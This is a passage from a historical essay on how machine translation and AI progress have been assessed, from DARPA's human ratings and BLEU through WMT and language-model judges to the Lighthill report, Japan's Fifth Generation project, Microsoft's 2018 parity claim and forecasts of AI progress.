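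A later paper, *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), suggests a different cause for the shortage. It describes the late 1970s as a boom in which money was easy to get. Researchers would declare the problems in their last proposal solved and promise something more ambitious in the next one, until the boom turned into a bust. Criticisms published in 1966 and 1969 can hardly have been the main cause of a bust that followed a boom ten years later, though they may have given officials a ready explanation for it.

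Jelinek's group at IBM was already comparing algorithms on fixed sets of training and test data, and Liberman writes that Wayne adopted this practice, so the idea of the common task did not come from Pierce either. The practice suited programs that learn probabilities from examples, because they need a large body of data anyway and researchers can tell from one number whether a change helped. Researchers on document search had been scoring their systems on shared collections since the 1960s, though Pierce had not attacked their field.

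On his blog, Earning My Turns, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira argued that steady, measurable progress in statistical speech recognition "finally undid ALPAC" and led DARPA to fund statistical translation. The tests also helped to spread statistical methods. Bob Moore, a computational linguist, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that in 1984 he was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful, but that he came to appreciate it through years of meetings, many organized by DARPA.

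Most of the credit for the form of the tests should therefore go to the statistical researchers. Pierce's letter probably contributed to the sponsors' insistence on testing, since the phrase about glamour and deceit comes from the letter, not the committee's report. ALPAC played a smaller part. It left machine translation with a reputation that made proof of progress necessary, but DARPA had been running common tests in speech recognition for about five years before it applied them to translation.

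### Three scores from thirty readers

DARPA's machine translation programme began in 1991 with three very different projects. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French, Pangloss relied on linguistic knowledge and human help to translate Spanish, and Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined statistics with linguistics to translate Japanese. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the organizers tried to compare them.

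Two of the organizers' first ideas failed. In 1992 they had professionals translate English newspaper articles about company mergers into the three languages, and the systems translated them back. Readers then answered questions about the results, but the organizers could not tell whether a wrong answer was due to the system or to the professional translator. They also asked panels of translators to grade the output on a scale the government used for human translators. It was hard to assemble enough experts for a week and harder to get them to agree, and the machines made so many strange errors that the organizers had to alter the scale.

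They replaced the panels with ordinary readers who knew only English. The resulting measures are close to Carroll's.

| Question | Carroll, 1966 | DARPA, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the English clear? | Intelligibility, 1 to 9, for isolated sentences | Fluency, 1 to 5, for each sentence in its passage |
| Does it keep the meaning? | Informativeness, 0 to 9: how much the original adds to the translation | Adequacy, 1 to 5: how much of each fragment of an expert translation is present in the machine's version |
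| What does the reader learn? | Not tested | Comprehension: six multiple-choice questions on each passage |

The organizers later renamed the comprehension test "informativeness", but unlike on Carroll's scale of that name, a high score means a good translation.

Surveys such as *Machine Translation Evaluation Resources and Methods* (Han, 2016) begin the history of human evaluation with Carroll's scales and continue it with DARPA's. The resemblance does not prove that one came from the other, since anyone judging translations is likely to ask whether they keep the meaning and whether they read well. White and his colleagues adopted adequacy and fluency to cover what the failed expert panels had measured, and the bibliography of *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) lists neither Carroll nor ALPAC.

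In January 1994, thirty readers each spent a day on the evaluation and made an average of 769 judgments. No reader saw two versions of the same passage, a precaution Carroll had also taken. The organizers converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

The best French-to-English system scored 0.554 for fluency, or about 3.2 on the original five-point scale. The best Japanese-to-English system scored 0.211, or about 1.8. Yet people who read output from the Japanese-to-English system that did best on comprehension answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing among six options. As in Orr and Small's tests, readers learned a good deal from very bad English.

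When the organizers repeated the evaluation that autumn, the systems' fluency scores seemed to have fallen. But the organizers had mixed in some of January's translations, and the new readers scored these lower than the January readers had. After adjusting for the stricter readers, White concluded that the systems had improved. ALPAC had no such check for its comparison with 1954.

### Counting matching words

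An evaluation that took thirty people a day was too slow and expensive for everyday research. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and his colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a measure that a computer could calculate in seconds. It compares a machine translation with one or more human translations of the same text, called references, and counts how many of the machine's words and word sequences also appear in a reference.

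A sentence from Carroll's experiment shows how this works. Suppose the reference is "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." Program A produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", and the careful human translator wrote "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." The table counts each translation's matches with the reference, ignoring punctuation.

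| Length of sequence | Program A | Careful human translator |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Two words | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Three words | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Four words | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Program A used "machine" twice, but the reference has it only once, so the second use does not count. Otherwise a program could score well by repeating a common word. The two-word matches for program A are "however by" and "every machine".

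BLEU adds up the matches for each length over the whole test set and turns them into four fractions, p1 to p4. It then calculates

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP penalizes translations that are too short, since a program could otherwise score well by printing only the words most likely to match. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Here both translations have ten words and the reference has eleven, so the penalty is 0.905. If BLEU used only one-word and two-word sequences, both translations would score 0.30. Papineni and his colleagues treated single-word matches as a stand-in for adequacy and longer matches for fluency.

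The example also shows BLEU's main weakness, which is that it rewards matching the reference's wording, whatever the sentence means. The human translator got the meaning wrong and program A got it right, but the human version has an extra three-word match. Such accidents partly cancel out over thousands of words, so researchers calculate BLEU for a whole test set and not for one sentence. Its inventors found that it agreed closely with human judgments on that scale.

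With BLEU, a group needed human translations of its test text only once. After that, researchers could change a program, translate the text again and see within minutes whether the score had risen. They could try hundreds of small changes that no sponsor would have paid thirty readers to judge. From 2003, statistical systems also adjusted their settings automatically to get the highest score on a sample text.

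### Translators who mark the errors

The yearly WMT tests, which began in 2006, kept human judges but changed their task several times. Judges first rated adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked competing translations, and from 2017 they gave scores from 0 to 100, mainly for adequacy. The organizers could not afford professional translators, so they used researchers and paid crowd workers as judges.

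*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google, tested whether that mattered. The researchers took two WMT test sets from 2020, one from English to German and one from Chinese to English, and ten translations of each, including several by human translators. Professional translators read each document in full, marked up to five errors in each segment (roughly a sentence), and classified every error by type and severity. The penalty was five points for a major error, one point for a minor error, and a tenth of a point for a minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse received a penalty of 25 points. Three translators marked each segment.

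The study also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same segments on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The table shows where the human translations ranked.

| Judges and method | English to German (3 human translations) | Chinese to English (2 human translations) |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own judges, 0 to 100 | 1st, 4th and 10th | 9th of 9 (only one judged) |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 5th | 2nd and 7th |
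| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |
| Professionals marking errors | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 1st and 2nd |

WMT's scores suggested that machines had overtaken some human translators, but professionals rated the human translations higher. They gave the best German machine translation an average of 2.02 penalty points per segment, compared with 0.75 to 1.41 for the human ones. Professionals put human translations first even when they didn't mark errors, so choosing better judges mattered more for this result than changing the scoring method. Professionals may prefer the way their own profession writes, but the study still made it hard to trust earlier claims of human parity that relied on crowd workers.

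Freitag and colleagues also found that the better automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did. These newer measures use neural networks to compare meanings, so a good translation doesn't lose points for using a synonym.

### Language models as judges

WMT has since adopted a cheaper form of error marking called error span annotation. Judges mark each faulty stretch of text as a major or minor error, without classifying the type of error, and then score the passage. In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues used it for all but two language pairs, which got the fuller error analysis. Kanojia and colleagues counted 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems in the 2026 evaluation. The organizers also planned a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which judges see several translations of the same text (WMT 2026). Side-by-side comparison makes small differences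 easier to see but may also exaggerate them, as Pfafflin's mixed sentences did, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Researchers now also use language models as judges. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, a 2026 study of translation for particular audiences, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored translations into five languages. Its scores correlated at 0.73 or higher with those of native speakers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human judges' scores typically correlate at about 0.48 with one another under the same method.

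Language models are less reliable at finding the errors themselves. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measures how closely judges agreed on which words to mark, where 1 means they marked exactly the same words. Agreement was 0.51 between people, and 0.39 to 0.44 between people and each of four language models. One model, however, was better than the human judges at recognizing passages without errors.

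Ordinary human judges may miss a lot too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that highly skilled translators found 90 percent of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, while WMT's judges had found only 21 percent of the errors the translators marked. Two automatic judges found 33 to 44 percent of the translators' errors. Some of the translators' extra marks may be matters of taste, but a language model that agrees with WMT's judges is agreeing with people who probably missed most of the errors.

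Church and Hestness raised a more basic objection to judging machines by how often they agree with people. Two people who disagree have a difference of opinion, but a computer may make mistakes that no person would make. A program can therefore disagree with people no more often than they disagree with one another and still be much worse than they are.

### The costs of testing by score

Early on, DARPA's organizers stopped scoring translations that novice translators had made with a system's help, because they found that the results depended on the translator's skill and the design of the screen. They wanted to measure the system alone, although they acknowledged that every translation system in regular use involved some human help. The change made the comparison cleaner, but it left out ALPAC's question about postediting, which was whether a person with a machine works faster or more cheaply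 than a person without one.

A shared test can also favour mature systems over new ideas. White noticed that the systems with the most training got the best results, whether that training was years of adding dictionary entries or a huge collection of translated text. He could not tell how much of a high score came from the method and how much from the accumulated material. A sponsor who funded only the highest-scoring systems might have dropped a better idea that was still at an early stage.

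The best-known danger is optimizing for the score. Once developers tuned statistical systems to raise BLEU, a higher BLEU score no longer proved that readers would prefer the output. The problem returned with language models. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that teams might have improved their systems using the same kind of automatic judge that the ranking relied on. The organizers combined several automatic measures to reduce this risk and said that human judges' results would replace the automatic ranking.

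Church and Hestness write that before the 1990s reviewers favoured papers from their own school of thought, and that numbers ended such quarrels. But they also see a drawback for the science, because they think the literature is turning into "a giant leaderboard" where a paper needs a better score but hardly needs an explanation. Karen Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, had already cautioned that DARPA's laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions, though she noted claims that the tests had raised performance significantly.

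Sponsors mostly care about their own tasks, and programs that did well in academic tests often did much worse on those tasks. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's Gap, after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who pointed it out. Some researchers have tried to test whether translations are good enough for a particular use. In the late 1990s White and a colleague, Kathryn Taylor, studied how good a translation had to be for tasks such as scanning, sorting or identifying a text's topic. Pfafflin had asked her engineers a similar question. WMT's 2026 test also gave systems instructions about formality, glossaries and file formats, so judges could consider whether a translation suited the person who had asked for it.

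## What happens when an authoritative assessment understates AI?

Shared tests measure what systems can do today. Funders also want to know where a field is heading, and they usually ask someone they trust, as the three American agencies asked ALPAC. If the assessment is too pessimistic, the damage depends heavily on whether whoever requested it controls the field's budget.

### Lighthill's two months

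In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for work on artificial intelligence (AI). Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, because most American researchers in the field wrote their programs for it. According to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), the Council also knew that the senior people at Edinburgh were quarrelling. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent report.

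Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, known for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and charged for 39 days. He finished in July 1972, and the Council published his report the next year with four replies, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces in full.

Lighthill's independence is in doubt. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Science Research Council had given him a preliminary steer. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, goes further and argues that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from the laboratory of Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group.

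### The bridge that Lighthill could not see

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that do useful work in place of people, such as reading print, recognizing speech or translating. Category C covered computer models of the brain and of human psychology. Category B, the bridge between them, was "building robots", by which he meant any program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining how people do it. Computer chess went into B, while a robot that packs parcels would go into A.

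He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped. He found mostly discouragement in B. Since only B joined the other two, he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by searching has to search through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. With ten options at every step, there are a hundred two-step sequences and ten billion ten-step ones. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in extensive human knowledge about one narrow subject. Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, succeeded for that reason. Chess programs played like good English club players,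 and he credited even that to the people who wrote the rules for judging a position.

Lighthill also had to address Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could move blocks on an imaginary table and discuss them in ordinary English. It had persuaded some researchers that the field was coherent. Lighthill praised it warmly, but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks, and that a wider subject would bring back the combinatorial explosion.

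Lighthill used ALPAC as part of his evidence. He called machine translation the most notorious disappointment in category A and described the Academy's 1966 verdict as "a conclusion not shaken by any subsequent developments". The US Air Force had been using Systran for about two years by then.

### The replies

The Council invited comments from four scientists, some of whom had mixed views of AI. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, but he objected to people who dismissed machine translation as intellectually worthless because it had failed as a technology. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had helped build the Edinburgh department, also took Lighthill's side, though he had some sympathy for a central category of basic research. He thought AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, and in his reply he proposed the name "cognitive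 science" for that work.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued for that category. He said B should stand for basic research into the mechanisms of intelligence, whether or not any animal or factory uses them. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding ways round it was their subject. He called Lighthill's doubt that such methods could ever cope with a large body of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could know yet. But he put British work about seven years behind the leading American laboratories and advised against spending a sum like £1 million on it at once. He wanted five to seven years of generous support for the few people who were good enough.

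Michie attacked Lighthill's methods. He said Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans named in the report, only read their papers, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the robotics work when he visited Edinburgh. Michie saw robots as "test gear" for theories, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics, and argued that nobody would call wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds.

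Lighthill's three categories may have come partly from Michie. Agar found that Michie, in his survey of British computing in the mid-1960s, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. The two pictures are so alike that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

In June 1973 the BBC showed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill spoke against Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford. The programme's description gave Lighthill's thesis as the claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. McCarthy's notes for the debate survive in SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973). Researchers compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is simple and convenient,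 so he planned to ask, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Lighthill had joked in his report that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. McCarthy noted that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to put a specialist in fluids in charge of the review.

McCarthy gave his considered answer in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left no place for AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving for its own sake. He also said Lighthill had repeated a mistake of the first chess programmers. Experiments had since shown that programs usually lost because they examined the wrong moves, and more rarely because they misjudged a position. Lighthill had cited automatic landing as a case where ordinary engineering beat AI. McCarthy replied that ordinary engineering was enough there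 because radio signals guide the aircraft to a runway known to be clear, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy complained that the field had a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers made a computer do something new without explaining how it worked. He also regretted that inventors of general schemes had published predictions that failed.

### How Lighthill's judgments aged

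Lighthill looked ahead 25 years and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. His forecast therefore had a date, which ALPAC's lacked.

| Lighthill's judgment in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Students of the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000 | None appeared by then, but large language models now fit the description |
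| Recognizing handwriting seemed "completely out of reach" | By the late 1990s banks used machines to read handwritten cheques |
| Spending on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" | Dictation software for continuous speech was on sale by 1997 |
| Chess programs were at club level, and learning methods did not apply to them | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by fast search; AlphaZero learned the game by playing itself in 2017 |
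| AI would split up, with its parts joining engineering or brain science | Research did become more specialized, but Edinburgh merged its departments of AI, cognitive science and computer science in 1998 |

Lighthill was right about general intelligence for the period he chose, and several of his correspondents were badly wrong. One told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. McCarthy bet £250 that a program would do better than amateur chess by 1978, and he lost. Lighthill's judgments on handwriting and speech were poorer, and both were in category A, the part of the field he wanted to support.

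The evidence in 1972 showed that general search methods had failed and that programs needed a lot of knowledge. Lighthill took this as a reason to expect little from basic research, which the evidence did not support. His argument assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge by hand. He considered programs that learn, but dismissed them as feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Sutherland conceded that nobody had a solution in sight for making a program develop its own rules of thumb, but that was as much a reason for research as against it.

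### What happened to British funding

Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes in *Brain boxes* (2025) that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977, recalls a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Neither account gives grant totals for the years before and after the report, so the size of the cut is uncertain.

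The timing supports them. No major new British effort began until the government's Alvey programme of 1983, and Edinburgh's academic staff in AI then grew from 4 to 15. Needham's change of advice supports them too. He had backed Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill still defended the change of direction that followed his report, writing that November that it had been a great help.

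But Edinburgh had troubles that Lighthill did not cause. Gregory had already left in 1970, and the university did its own review before reorganizing the subject in 1974. The new department kept working through the lean years and produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. A panel of the Council's own computing committee had recommended special encouragement for the field, but Lighthill's report gave the Council an authority to cite for doing the opposite. The report probably held back British work on robotics and language for about ten years, although Britain might have cut some of that work anyway.

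The evidence is weak for accounts that extend the damage much further. One is the abstract of a 2019 talk by the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which blamed the report for a drastic reduction in AI funding across the world. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency from paying for work without a direct military purpose, which would have reduced funding for American laboratories whatever Lighthill had written. The Communications of the ACM column also shows that the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members when the report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, while its parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and these figures are little evidence about Britain, but a field in worldwide collapse would not normally nearly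 triple its membership.

### Forecasters and the mathematics olympiad

Lighthill worked alone and was free to choose his approach. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization, used a more careful procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks, and 89 superforecasters, whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. Participants estimated probabilities individually, debated them in teams and then revised their estimates.

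The institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), drew attention mainly for its estimates of the risk of disaster. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years, and the institute checked these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the level AI reached by mid-2025.

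| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The median expert had expected AI to reach gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

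One miss on an event given a 2.3 percent probability proves little. Four misses in the same direction are harder to excuse, although they aren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all the scores together. The forecasters also had some warning. In June 2022, as the tournament began, Google announced a model that solved about half of the MATH problems, up from a best result below 10 percent a year earlier. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a high score by 2025. Superforecasters often start from the usual rate of change, which probably hurt their forecasts here.

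The superforecasters' defenders can point out that the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the near-term questions. The misses also do not show that 0.38 percent was too low an estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. AI solving olympiad problems early is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but whether such AI would kill everyone is a separate question. Still, anyone who cited the superforecasters' low figure as a reason to ignore AI was relying on people who had underrated its progress.

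The tournament controlled no budget, and no sponsor or laboratory is known to have changed its plans because of it. The press, including the *Economist*, brought its estimates of extinction risk into public debate. The benchmark forecasts got much less attention until they turned out wrong.

### Ninety-five percent

In July 2025 NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together over networks, issued the third assessment, *The GenAI Divide*, by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues. They wrote that companies had put $30 to $40 billion into generative AI and that 95 percent of organizations were getting "zero return". On 18 August *Fortune* reported that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing.

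The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. They counted a specialized tool as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The percentages below are shares of the organizations in the study.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
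|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Specialized or built-in tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The famous 95 percent is everyone outside the 5 percent in the bottom row. It includes the 40 percent of organizations that had never looked at a specialized tool and another 40 percent that had looked but never run a pilot. Of those that ran one, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20). For general-purpose chatbots, four fifths succeeded (40 ÷ 50), though the bar for success was lower. The researchers confused the share of organizations with the share of pilots before *Fortune* did, writing in their summary that just 5 percent of pilots were extracting value.

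Critics also objected that managers at conferences are not a random sample of companies, and that an interviewee's impression of profit is not a measurement of it. The researchers also had an interest in the answer. They blamed the failures on tools that do not remember or learn from their users, and recommended networked agents, which NANDA works on.

The researchers did disclose some of this. They called their figures directionally accurate and said the figures came from interviews in which companies might have defined success differently. A McKinsey survey published in March 2025 also supported the general direction, with more than 80 percent of respondents saying generative AI had not yet had a tangible effect on their company's overall profits. It is fair to conclude that few companies could show large gains from specialized AI tools in early 2025.

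This does not mean the tools did not work, or would not work soon. The study covered only the first half of 2025, and a pilot that had not paid off by then could still pay off later. The researchers also reported that employees at over 90 percent of the companies used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought a subscription. Time saved that way would rarely appear in a company's accounts as a return on AI.

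Investors seemed to react within a day or so. On 19 August the Nasdaq index fell about 1.5 percent, Nvidia 3.5 percent and Palantir more than 9 percent, and many newspapers named the study as a cause. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the chairman of the Federal Reserve, so nobody can say how much of the fall the study caused. The fall did not last. By the end of October Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, more than any company before it, and the large technology companies had raised their spending on data centres again.

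## What happens when an authoritative assessment overstates AI?

When sponsors trust an assessment that is too optimistic, they fund the work, so the errors usually come to light within a few years. Errors in an assessment that is too pessimistic are harder to discover, because sponsors who trust it stop funding the work that would prove it wrong, and nobody else may do it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

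In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and presented a ten-year plan for a new generation of computers. Tohru Moto-oka, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, had led the committee behind the plan. Engineers classified the four earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth was to be distinguished by its ability to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with people.

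The planners chose to build it around logic programming. In a language such as Prolog, a programmer writes facts ("Anna is Ben's mother") and rules ("a parent's mother is a grandmother"), and the computer answers questions by chaining them together. Each step in the chain is one logical inference. Computers of the time managed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the plan called for 100 million to a billion.

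It also listed uses for this speed, including a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The system would translate 90 percent of a text correctly, leave the rest to people, and cost at most 30 percent as much as human translation. Fifteen years earlier, ALPAC had found that this approach, called postediting, was more expensive than freelance translation.

There was little evidence for these targets. Programs that reasoned with hand-written rules had worked in a few narrow subjects, as Dendral had in chemistry, and chips were getting cheaper. But nobody had shown that such programs failed to understand ordinary language because they ran too slowly.

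The plan alarmed other governments, which had watched Japanese companies take much of the world market for cars and memory chips. Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference and then set up the committee that proposed the Alvey programme. The programme was worth £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. American computer companies formed a joint research company, MCC, in Texas. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on aims such as building a self-driving military vehicle. The computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens opened a shared research centre in Munich, according to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, an online encyclopedia article.

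Some of those who raised the alarm had something to gain. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to respond. Feigenbaum had pioneered the rule-based programs central to the Japanese plan and had helped found companies that sold them. DARPA's managers probably wanted a large computing programme anyway, and Japan gave them an argument that Congress would listen to.

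The project showed its final machines in June 1992. The largest had several hundred parallel processors and passed 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. The machines ran experimental programs that proved theorems and reasoned about legal cases, but nobody could hold a conversation with them, and the project produced no translation service. The New York Times described the effort as "fizzling to a close" without technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, told reporters that critics had once called it too reckless and now complained that it had missed its grand goals.

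Sources give similar figures for the Fifth Generation project's cost in yen but different ones in dollars. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, while Akarinohon's article gives a little less than ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. The dollar figures differ because Ishikawa converted at 130 yen to the dollar and Akarinohon at about 178. The yen roughly doubled in value during the project.

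The planners designed special machines for logic programs, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy anything else. The planners also assumed, as Lighthill had, that people would write down the knowledge the machines needed. While the project was running, IBM's researchers began to extract that knowledge from text instead.

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, was more sympathetic when the project closed. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised it for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software, and for large gains from parallel processing. He conceded that its economic impact so far was probably close to zero but thought it would probably turn out to be enormous. That has not happened. Parallel processing did become essential to AI, but on chips that companies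 had developed mainly for computer graphics.

Bibel also argued that the public had mistaken a vision for the project's final targets. He was partly right, because governments abroad read a list of hopes as a forecast of what Japan would have by 1992. But the plan was easy to read that way because it included a promise of 90 percent accuracy at 30 percent of the cost.

### Parity, one sentence at a time

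In March 2018, 24 Microsoft researchers announced that a machine had matched professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) describes their test of a neural system on about 2,000 sentences of Chinese news from the 2017 WMT evaluation. They found the existing human translations poor, so they paid professionals to make new ones.

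Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version and scored from 0 to 100 how well the English kept the meaning. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the human translators' scores. The best versions of their system met that definition and scored significantly higher than amateurs recruited online.

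The researchers stated their definition and limited their claim to this kind of text and this language pair. They also published their data, which allowed two other groups to retest the same translations within six months.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, of the universities of Zurich and Edinburgh, suspected that judging sentences one at a time hid the machine's faults. They asked professional translators to compare the machine's version with the human one, without telling them which was which. Some translators saw isolated sentences and others saw whole articles. They judged either how well the English kept the meaning of the Chinese or, without seeing the Chinese, how good the English was. The table shows which version they preferred, based on about 200 judgments per row.

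| What the translators judged | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row resembles Microsoft's test and nearly repeats its result. Even professionals had no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences. The other three rows all favoured the human translator by a significant margin. One reason is that the machine translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its wording consistent. In one article it gave a new phone service three different names, which a reader who saw only one of the sentences could not notice.

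In Pfafflin's 1965 experiment, presenting sentences in isolation made machine translation look worse, because the English was garbled and readers needed the context to understand it. By 2018 the individual sentences were clear and the remaining faults were in how they fit together, so judging sentences in isolation made machine translation look better than it was.

Antonio Toral and his colleagues at Groningen and Dublin checked where the Chinese test sentences came from. Half were English news sentences that translators had put into Chinese for the evaluation, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into their original language. This is easier because translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original's structure. The human translations were significantly better on the half that Chinese journalists had written, but the difference was not significant on the other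 half. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished human from machine translations more reliably.

Members of the two groups then wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) together. They found significantly more errors in the machine translation than in the professionals' and concluded that weaknesses in the test had produced the finding of parity. Those weaknesses were normal practice in the field at the time, so Microsoft had not designed the test to favor its own system. The method was good enough to rank weaker systems but stopped working when machine translation came close to human quality.

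The WMT organizers responded quickly, and from 2019 they used only texts first written in the source language and began to show judges sentences in context. Claims of parity continued, but in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral rejected all the claims from the 2019 evaluation except the one for English to German.

These results are for systems from 2018 and 2019. The best systems of 2025 outscored the human translation in most of WMT's language pairs, though usually not when professionals did the judging. Microsoft's announcement was a few years early, which mattered to anyone who replaced a translator because of it in 2018, though there is no good record of how many people did.

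### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made his best-known forecast at a conference in the city in 2016. He said it was completely obvious that within five years neural networks would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. It might take ten, he added, but "we've got plenty of radiologists already", as The New Republic quotes him. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that neither objected.

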